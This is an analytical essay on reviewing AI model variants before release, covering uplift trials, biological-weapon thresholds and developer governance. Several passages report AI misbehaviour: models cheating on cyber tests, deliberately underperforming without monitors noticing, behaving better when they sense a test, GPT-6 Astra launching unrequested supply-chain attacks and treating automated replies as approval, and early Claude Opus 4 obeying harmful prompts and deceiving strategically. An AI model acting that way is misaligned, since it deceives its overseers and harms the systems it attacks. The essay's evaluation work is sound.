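Improvements to the harness, the software that gives an agent its tools and runs it through a task, can be mistaken for improvements to the model. In the Institute's network test, a fault in the simulated router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended, so the results probably overstate what the two Astra models could do against a real network. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still failed every time, the fault doesn't explain the difference between the models.

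Models sometimes succeed at a test by cheating. The Institute found that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined tried to cheat in its cyber tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. A variant that cheats more may score higher without being better at the intended task. Someone has to read the transcripts to check for this, and a new tendency to break the rules may itself be worth reporting.

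### False reassurance

Weak elicitation can hide a difference between the two models. When AISI let agents use more computing power, both the agents' measured abilities and the apparent pace of progress changed. If both models fail a task under a low computing limit, testers should raise the limit for both before concluding that neither can do it.

A model copy trained without refusals can still withhold information. On one demanding biology test, Anthropic found that such a copy of Opus 4 planned to leave out detail for safety reasons in around 2% of the transcripts where it reasoned at length. That was too rare to change the result much, but Anthropic only found it by reading the model's reasoning. A higher rate could make a capable copy appear to lack knowledge it has.

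A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in them weren't substantial evidence of good or bad alignment.

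Researchers can partly correct for this by looking only at runs where neither model voiced suspicion. But a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform when told to, without its monitors detecting it. This doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted, but it means a reviewer can't conclude that a low score is genuine just because the model's reasoning mentions no suspicion or plan to underperform.

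### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The Institute gave the models hard security exercises in a simulation where previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the tools' responses, so no agent could reach a real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (one that reaches its targets through software they rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The Institute had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

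A gap of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. If Astra and Sol had the same number of runs, each needed at least 48 to produce the reported percentages, and even with 48, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.006. Astra's exact rate is less certain, because OpenAI's system card, published 25 days before the Institute's post, reports attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The two figures may come from different versions of the test or different definitions of an attack. Anyone who cites them in a review should find out why they differ.

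The rate also depended heavily on the instructions. When the Institute explicitly said the internet was off limits, Astra attacked in only 2 of 500 runs, down from 60 of 499. This suggests clearer instructions would help a lot, although the true rate with them could still be about 1%.

It's less clear whether Astra attempted more attacks than Sol or was just better at completing them. The percentages count only completed attacks, so a model that tried equally often but failed more would have a lower score. Counting attempts and successes separately would settle this. Astra also often asked for permission first. Help Net Security notes that the two older models never did. Astra sometimes took an automated reply as approval, even after writing in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

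OpenAI and the Institute point out that Astra often suspected the environment was simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, we can infer much less from the result about how it behaves outside a test. But a model's belief that it is in a simulation is weak protection, because in earlier incidents other developers' models attacked real systems after wrongly concluding that parts of their surroundings were simulated.

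OpenAI's own comparison favoured Astra. The company took 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff, kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, and had both models continue from there. Its monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its runs and Sol in 2.8%, but excluding the tasks where either model did so changed the gap in flagged actions only slightly. These actions are so rare that 200 runs per model would most likely have turned up none.

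Both findings can be right. Astra may be more careful than Sol in ordinary coding work but more dangerous when it is stuck on a hard security problem and appears to have internet access. A reviewer who averaged the results would miss the warning, and one who looked only at the Institute's test might wrongly conclude that Astra behaves worse everywhere.

### Early versions of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had a clearer case in 2025, when early copies of Claude Opus 4, saved during training, followed harmful system prompts. In simulations, they tried to buy stolen identities for users and looked for nuclear material. They also almost always agreed to act as apps that deceived their customers, for example by selling sham medical products. Earlier Claude models had done this much less often.

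While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. Restoring it was part of the repair. Anthropic didn't think the omission was the sole cause, however, and it took several other changes to the fine-tuning before the problem largely disappeared. The final model returned to roughly the earlier models' rate on the deceptive-app test, and testers could get it to obey the harmful system prompts only rarely and with much more effort. (Anthropic then released it with stricter safeguards, mainly because it couldn't rule out dangerous ability in biology.)

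The evidence for the repair is incomplete because Anthropic had no results from Apollo Research's tests on the final model. Apollo had tested an early snapshot, found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot even internally. Anthropic believed that the same obedience to harmful prompts explained most of these results, and it relied on similar scenarios of its own to check the final model. Its explanation is plausible, especially since Apollo's tests often told the model to pursue a goal at any cost. Still, the direct way to confirm a repair is to repeat the test that found the problem, then add new tests that the people making the repair haven't seen.

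A developer that saved snapshots of the model throughout training can test them to find when the dangerous answers began, then look at what it changed around that time. It can also list the datasets that differ between the predecessor and the variant, and retrain a small copy with a suspect dataset added or removed. For Opus 4, Anthropic generally repeated its tests on every snapshot and found that some did better on weapons questions and others on cyber tasks. It included the scores achieved by any snapshot in its final capabilities report. This was cautious, because an ability that appeared once in training may still be in the released model.

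### How fine-tuning changes other behaviour

Adding training data can weaken refusals as easily as leaving it out. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) found that a handful of harmful examples could undo much of a model's refusal training. Ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened it, though less. A model fine-tuned on customer-service conversations could lose refusals this way.

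Fine-tuning can also cause bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the training examples so that users asked for insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone can't have been the cause. The intentions that the examples implied the assistant had seem to have mattered more.

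That model still refused harmful requests far more often than one trained to comply with them, so it could have passed a refusal test. After fine-tuning, testers should also ask the model open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, even if the developer has only changed how it writes code.

Fine-tuning may also restore dangerous knowledge. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered the training data to prevent dangerous abilities. The filtering was effective and selective, but might not withstand fine-tuning. A fine-tuned variant of a filtered model therefore needs a new capability test, even if its predecessor failed every dangerous task.

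## Measuring how much the model helps a would-be attacker

If the variant can do more than its predecessor, reviewers have to estimate how much closer it would bring an attacker to causing severe harm. In cybersecurity, testers can measure this fairly directly by letting the model attack a simulated network. In biology and chemistry, testers use substitutes because they can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon. These range from exam questions, which take an afternoon to run, to laboratory trials that last for months. The quick tests differ greatly from what an attacker would have to do, and the realistic ones usually finish too late to inform the release decision.

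### Question sets and long tasks

Testers usually start with question sets, because they can run them on both models within hours. The scores show whether a model has the relevant knowledge. A low score is fairly reassuring if the testers tried hard, since a model that gets the basics wrong probably can't guide anybody through the process. A high score is harder to interpret, because experts write the questions in technical language, and a beginner might not think to ask them or might not notice a wrong answer.

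Comparing the model with human experts is of limited use. On a virology test from SecureBio, which develops biological tests for AI models, experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic used that score as its threshold when it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed it.

Another set had 33 questions about biological weapons, and outside experts graded the answers by hand. Opus 4 did better than human experts on 17 questions and Sonnet 3.7 on 18, both well below the threshold of 27. Anthropic considered these scores unreliable because of the human grading. Reviewers who relied on them would have concluded that Opus 4 was no more dangerous than Sonnet 3.7, but a trial with human participants in the same round of testing suggested that Opus 4 was more dangerous.

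Testers also have to decide how many attempts to count. On a set of questions about unusual but harmless biology, Opus 4 averaged 45%, or 81% if testers counted only the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic relied on the average, because an attacker wouldn't know which of the 30 answers was right. Repeating a request helps an attacker get past refusals, but it's much less useful for finding a correct answer unless the attacker can check the answers.

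Long tasks come closer to real work. The model acts as an agent, and testers grade the result against a detailed marking scheme. A run may take from minutes to a day, but specialists need far longer to write the task and the scheme. On its two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the danger, a score above 80% as a sign that the model had reached the threshold, and anything between as a reason for more testing. Opus 4's best scores from five attempts at each task were 83% and 72%.

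As in OpenAI's health tests, the length of an answer can affect these scores. A year later, Claude Mythos 5 scored 77% on the first task, slightly less than the earlier Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's answers were shorter and often skipped small steps that earned marks, and it didn't think the model had become less capable.

### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get useful help from the model. They usually write an assessment instead of giving a score. For Opus 4, biosecurity staff from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days testing versions with and without trained refusals. According to Anthropic, they found substantially more risk in some parts of the process than before, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. A different expert spent two days on novel weapons and found Opus 4 about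 as capable as a copy of Sonnet 3.7 without refusals. A release review needs this kind of comparison with an earlier model, but this one rests on one person's opinion.

Specialists also get more out of a model than beginners would. In chemistry tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model's help improved with the user's expertise. Red-teaming may therefore overstate the danger from novices while measuring the danger from experts fairly well. Some of the experts also judged the feasibility of plans they had helped the model produce, and people tend to rate their own work generously.

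### Uplift trials and the uplift ratio

An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. In the cheaper kind, both groups write plans, which experts grade. The participants need only a day or two, but recruiting them, agreeing on a marking scheme and grading the plans may add weeks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of seven AI developers, lists only Anthropic as having reported such a trial.

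The uplift ratio is the average score of the group with the model divided by the average score of the control group, which works without it. If the groups score 60% and 30%, the ratio is 2.

The ratio becomes unstable when the control score is low. Suppose the group with the model scores 20%. If the control group scores 4%, the ratio is 5, but if it scores 8%, the ratio is 2.5. In a control group of ten, one participant scoring 40 points higher than expected would make that difference. If the two groups had scored 80% and 40%, four extra points for the control group would have lowered the ratio only from 2 to about 1.8.

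A high control score causes a different problem by capping the ratio. Nobody can score more than 100%, so if the control group scores 50%, the ratio can't exceed 2 however much the model helps. Reviewers should always ask for both groups' scores and the difference between them, as well as the ratio.

### The trial for Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans.

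| Group | Average score | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The rounded scores for Opus 4 give 63 ÷ 25 = 2.52, which matches the reported ratio apart from rounding. Anthropic's threat analysis had set the acceptable limit at 2.8 and the level of significant additional risk at 5. Opus 4 was within the acceptable limit, but Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold for its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. It was satisfied that Sonnet 4 had not reached that threshold.

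That caution looks right, because the trial was too small to tell 2.5 from 2.8. If the ± figures are 95% margins, a standard approximation gives the margin on the logarithm of the ratio as

√((13 ÷ 25)² + (13 ÷ 63)²) ≈ 0.56

Since e^0.56 is about 1.75, the range runs from 2.52 ÷ 1.75 to 2.52 × 1.75, or roughly 1.4 to 4.4. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group.

No model could have reached the upper limit, a ratio of 5, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, since the largest possible gain was 75. The trial could therefore clear a model or leave the question open, but it could hardly have shown that a model was over the upper limit. A developer can avoid this problem by estimating the control score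 in a small pilot before setting the limits.

The scores also don't measure the chance of success. All the participants made critical errors, and a plan that earns 63% of the marks can still fail because of one such error. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, reported that Opus 4 had advised novices more effectively than earlier models. That is a fair description, but the scores don't show that people with Opus 4 were two and a half times as likely to end up with a weapon. Anthropic was unsure how uplift in such tests translates into the real world, and it regarded written plans as a much weaker guide than real attempts.

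For the older Sonnet 3.7, the ratio was 1.53. This suggests a large increase with Opus 4, but the comparison is uncertain because Sonnet 3.7 was tested in an earlier round and the graders later changed the marking scheme. For a release review, it would be better to run three groups at once, one with the internet alone, one with the predecessor and one with the variant. If individual scores vary as much as the Opus 4 margins suggest, about a dozen people per group would usually be enough to detect a 25-point difference between the two models. Detecting a 10-point difference would take more than 60 per group.

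### A trial in a physical laboratory

Written plans leave out the practical skill of laboratory work, which many biologists regard as a major obstacle for beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help with this work. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The five tasks represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the virus was harmless. Nobody gave the participants instructions for the tasks or told them which materials to use, and the assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

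Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of three core tasks as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial doesn't show whether the models helped or hindered. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been about 1.2.

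The tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting doubled odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial with a success rate of 6.6% in the control group needs roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled success rate.

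Other measurements suggest that the models did help somewhat. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of the control group. They also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers split the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and the estimated probability that the effect is positive is 85.5%. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the results, it carries less weight than the main one. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each step doesn't give the uplift for a longer project, since the same statistical model estimates a ratio of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together. The interval's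 upper end of 2.62 also isn't comparable with Anthropic's limit of 2.8, because the first is a ratio of success rates in a laboratory and the second is a ratio of marks for written plans.

The AI models helped little, even though they had done very well on biology question sets. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences, and novices may not have been able to tell. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users. More practice with AI, or better software around it, might have changed the result.

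The trial also shows why a developer can't wait for this kind of evidence. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, which ended in August 2025, and the results didn't appear until February 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do, and no comparable laboratory trial with a 2026 model seems to be public. The result gives reviewers a reason not to equate exam scores with practical success, but they can't use it to clear a model that is a year newer.

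### Trials with a 2026 model

Developers have tested newer models on paper. For Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic had seven PhD chemists work with the model and three work with only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better, and the overall uplift was moderate. But the control group had only three people, so each person's result counts for a third of its average.

In a second trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the work, but close examination found critical gaps in every plan. Participants' own reports are a rather weak measure of uplift. In the laboratory trial, the people with AI came to think less of its help as the weeks went on, even though they were getting further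 than the control group.

Anthropic ran a harmless exercise in which six two-person teams, each with a biologist and an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on three teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. Two of the teams with a general microbiologist beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the designs would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

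This may mean that Mythos 5 can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. It doesn't show that general teams had an advantage, because they would still take the top two places one time in five if the model made the teams equal and luck decided the order. Specialists may still have had a small advantage, which a contest between six teams could easily hide. Every team had the model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate and wasn't measured against a control group.

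### The two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

The threshold determines whether any of these results matters for a release. For these weapons, Anthropic's policy has two thresholds, which its system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then use, a known type of weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

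CB-2 covers novel weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic's example of such a team has millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top universities. Perhaps only hundreds of people in the world are specialists of the kind Anthropic has in mind.

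The two thresholds require different experiments. For CB-1, testers should compare beginners who have the model with beginners who don't, as Hong and colleagues did. For CB-2, they need to know whether capable generalists with the model can match the best specialists, and a beginner's failure to keep cells alive is almost no evidence about that.

### The new wording of May 2026

Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold on May 26, 2026, to make it "better track the threat model of concern". In February, Anthropic described the threat as "moderately resourced" groups, such as teams with expert support, producing novel weapons with damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new wording covers somewhat less destructive weapons, which makes it stricter for developers. But it also requires the model to replace a rare specialist rather than help a team, which makes the threshold harder to reach. According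 to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a record of companies' terms and policies, Anthropic presented the revision as a clarification rather than a substantive change.

The difference mattered within weeks. In February, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, couldn't yet give uplift to well-resourced groups working on novel weapons. In June, it said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", so the reason it gave in February for being below the threshold no longer held. Under the new wording, however, Mythos 5 could significantly help such a group and still fall short of CB-2, because it didn't replace the group's specialists.

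There are still good reasons for the new wording. Almost any useful scientific tool helps a team of experts, so a threshold based on help alone would be hard to apply and might cover ordinary research software. If a shortage of top specialists currently prevents these attacks, it makes sense to ask whether a model removes that obstacle. But when a developer changes a threshold shortly before a model approaches it, reviewers should judge the model under both versions and report both results, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the change in definition.

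### Why Anthropic treats one threshold as met and the other as not

Anthropic says it is difficult to determine with full confidence whether Mythos 5 reaches the CB-1 threshold, and that it would assume the model does unless it found compelling evidence to the contrary. It found no such evidence in the test results. Mythos 5 scored 56% on the virology test where experts averaged 22.1%, and red-teamers found that it gave specific, usable information that would save even specialists substantial time.

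Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2 but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The most important weaknesses were that it rarely produced ideas reviewers considered new, though it was good at combining published knowledge, and that its strategic judgement was poor. It carried out plans after identifying flaws in them and underestimated how errors add up over a long project. Anthropic adds that, in its experience, models do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that eliciting their best scientific work still takes considerable skill.

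Anthropic treats the CB-1 threshold as met when it can't tell whether a model has reached it, but treats the CB-2 threshold as not met when in doubt. The practical difference was smaller than the labels make it sound, at least for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5, the version for general use, with almost all biology questions blocked because it was concerned about misuse.

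Anthropic also treated two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though for Mythos 5.1 it did so "with some uncertainty". Opus 5.5's results were close to those of Mythos 5.1, so they give little reason for more confidence.

### When the tests stop ruling anything out

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that the result no longer helps with the decision. This can happen long before they reach 100%. Mythos 5 scored 56% on the virology test, but the threshold was the experts' 22.1%, which models passed in early 2025. Passing it again gives reviewers no new information about CB-1. A saturated test may still be useful for comparing a variant with its predecessor, because its scores can still rank models. On the virology test, Opus 4.8 scored 47% and Opus 4.7 scored 50%, both below Mythos 5.

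Low scores on objective tests used to support a finding that a model had "not crossed" a threshold. Once models pass those tests, the finding rests on the opinion of a few people who were in a position to notice the model's weaknesses. Any such finding is open to a serious objection, because these people work for the developer or under contract to it, and the developer wants to release the model. They could also probably find weaknesses in any model, since human specialists have them too.

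*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis of the public evidence, supports much of this objection but agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't reach CB-2. It notes that the judgement may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. It also suggests that one automated test may have underestimated the model, because the human participants had perhaps two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of these risks for Mythos 5.1.

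A judgement can still be specific enough to check. Other experts could test claims such as "it rarely has new ideas" and "it carries out plans that it knows are flawed" on the next model. But Anthropic had no way of checking in a laboratory whether Mythos 5's biological designs would work, so nobody would know if an idea that reviewers dismissed as speculation would have succeeded.

Developers can also write harder tests. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe how SecureBio has been moving from testing what models know about biology to testing whether they expand harmful abilities. Anthropic uses two tests with unpublished data, so models can't have memorised the answers. On one of them, Mythos 5 did better than 90% of a group of 57 skilled people at predicting how biological sequences behave. Anthropic describes both tests as early indicators of abilities that are necessary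 but not sufficient for the danger. A poor result would be reassuring, but Mythos 5 did well, so these tests no longer support the finding that it falls short.

When it is hard to judge whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, the most practical response is to make less depend on that judgement. Anthropic did this with its threshold for automated AI research. By early 2026, it found that ruling out that a model had crossed this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it wrote the kind of risk report that its policy would have required if the model had. Doing the same in biology has greater drawbacks, because blocking most biology questions also shuts out students, doctors and researchers.

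For a variant of a model like Mythos 5, more exam questions would probably add little. Testers would learn more by giving the variant the flawed plans that its predecessor carried out and seeing whether it now objects, and by having experts judge its new ideas without knowing which model they are using. If the variant does clearly better on both, the main argument for "not crossed" no longer holds, even if its exam scores haven't changed.

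## Who carries out the review and who decides

Specialists measure a variant's uplift, but others decide whether to release it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes that decision, alone or with one colleague. Directors can intervene, but the companies' rules mostly let executives act first and inform the board afterwards. Outside testers have gained better access since September 2026, but they can still influence a launch only by giving advice and publishing their work.

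### OpenAI

The review process is easiest to follow in OpenAI's 2025 framework. The team that tests a model sends its results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or asks for deeper testing. If the model has crossed one, the group also reviews the planned safeguards and assesses the residual risk. It then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends tighter limits or stronger safeguards.

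None of this binds OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone they designate. Leadership makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. It can also decide without the group, which can't "filibuster", or block a launch by dragging out its review. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles any question the members can't. A member who objected to several launches in a row might worry about not being reappointed.

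Only the board can reverse leadership's decisions or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but leadership doesn't have to wait for the committee before launching a model.

The advisory group decides whether a changed model falls under the framework when this is unclear. It can also fast-track an urgent report, with its chair and the leadership coordinating an immediate response. A tester who gets an alarming new answer from a variant would probably want both a ruling on whether the framework applies and a fast-tracked report.

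It's less clear how much of this arrangement was still in place after the summer of 2026. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI was also rewriting the framework by then, but it used the existing thresholds when it judged Astra on September 1.

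In November, OpenAI described its new safety reviews for employee use and public release. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, oversees the process. The reviewers "may" review their conclusions with the advisory group, which under the 2025 framework reviewed every launch the framework covered. The word "may" could just be loose drafting in a public summary, but anyone judging an OpenAI review should ask whether the advisory group was consulted.

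### Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, internal specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and which releases or training plans can go ahead.

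The policy has no rule for what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree. The officer's duties include approving releases, so on a natural reading either of them can stop a release. But the officer is an employee of the company that the chief executive runs.

After approving a Risk Report, the two officers "promptly" share it and their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Version 2 of the policy, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, was stricter about timing and required the officers to tell both bodies about a decision to deploy a model before carrying it out. This gave the board and the trust a chance to object before customers had the model, though not a vote.

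Both the board and the trust do have to approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. This makes sense, because executives under commercial pressure will be attracted to the argument that competitors are doing it anyway. But it also gives executives an incentive to claim that a model's absolute risk is low, since they can then approve it themselves, whereas they need permission if they admit that the risk is high and point to competitors. The policy doesn't assign anyone else to check which argument they are really relying on.

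If a dangerous variant appears between two Risk Reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer would still have to approve its release. The trust receives regular briefings, but the policy doesn't require anyone to tell it about a particular variant before launch.

### Google DeepMind

On paper, Google DeepMind's reviewers can veto a general release, which OpenAI's advisory group cannot do. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) covers models that reach a Critical Capability Level for misuse. The company develops safeguards and a safety case for these models. The "appropriate corporate governance body" then reviews the case, and general release goes ahead only if that body approves.

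The veto's value depends on who sits on the body, and the 2025 update doesn't name the body or its members. If the executives responsible for the product have most of the votes, the arrangement may be no more independent than OpenAI's. The 2025 rule also applied only to general availability, so the company could perhaps have run a limited preview before approval. The later version that Flynn and colleagues described covers external launches.

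Google DeepMind also aims to share information with government authorities if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It doesn't promise to do so, but sharing the information would involve people with no stake in the launch.

### Government testers

Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release, by agreement with the developers. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that their first joint test, in 2024, compared an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. The updated model completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts, more than its predecessor did. It also gave "answers that should have been prevented" when testers used jailbreaks.

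The US institute had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered testing before and after release. It could warn a developer but couldn't stop a launch.

OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors both early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. The US institute tested cyber and biological capabilities, and the British one tested cyber and chemical capabilities, among other areas. Testers need early versions so that the developer has time to act on a warning, and they need the final version because only that one shows what customers will get.

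The US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By November 2026, Johnson (2026) was referring to a federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. This is probably the same body, renamed again. Amodei suggested that Congress could give it the power to decide when developers must pause, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

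His wider proposal, as Mathur reports it, would have government agencies or licensed private organisations run mandatory tests, and would let regulators block training and internal use as well as commercial releases. The power over internal use could matter most for a dangerous variant, since a company's own agents may be running it long before any customer does.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

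Until the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators mostly worked remotely. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had remote access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. METR disclosed these terms at the top of its post.

In September, Amodei promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release, talk to staff, and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. An embedded evaluator could learn about a dangerous variant within hours, while one who receives only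 the finished model might never see a variant that the company quietly withdrew.

Anthropic began giving METR this access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises that METR will publish its results, although Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluators, and Johnson lists all three as embedded by the end of November. SecureBio's expertise is the most relevant for a variant with new biological abilities.

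A developer that has an evaluator working on site still decides for itself whether to release a model. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models. That is a fair statement of accountability, but it also means Anthropic can launch a model over an evaluator's objection. Apollo Research had no veto over Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and Anthropic judged for itself whether its own fix had worked.

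METR's six-person team also can't read everything a large AI company produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs compares the team unfavourably with the resident examiners at large banks and expects it to spend most of its capacity keeping up. This is a strong objection to treating embedded evaluation as an audit of the whole company, but it applies less to a release review, where six people could spend a week on one variant and the tests that prompted the review.

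### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments are narrower than Altman's promise suggested:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
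- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two agreeing its scope.
- Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour, has six weeks on site to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers find and fix problems during training.

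None of these assignments covers whether a model helps people build weapons, so all four teams could do their jobs perfectly and still miss a new variant that started giving dangerous biology answers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's primary function. He still thinks the four are good choices and the work is worth doing. Transluce may get closer to release decisions in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to run a second assessment that includes how test results inform those decisions.

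The evaluators also have limited contact with staff. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

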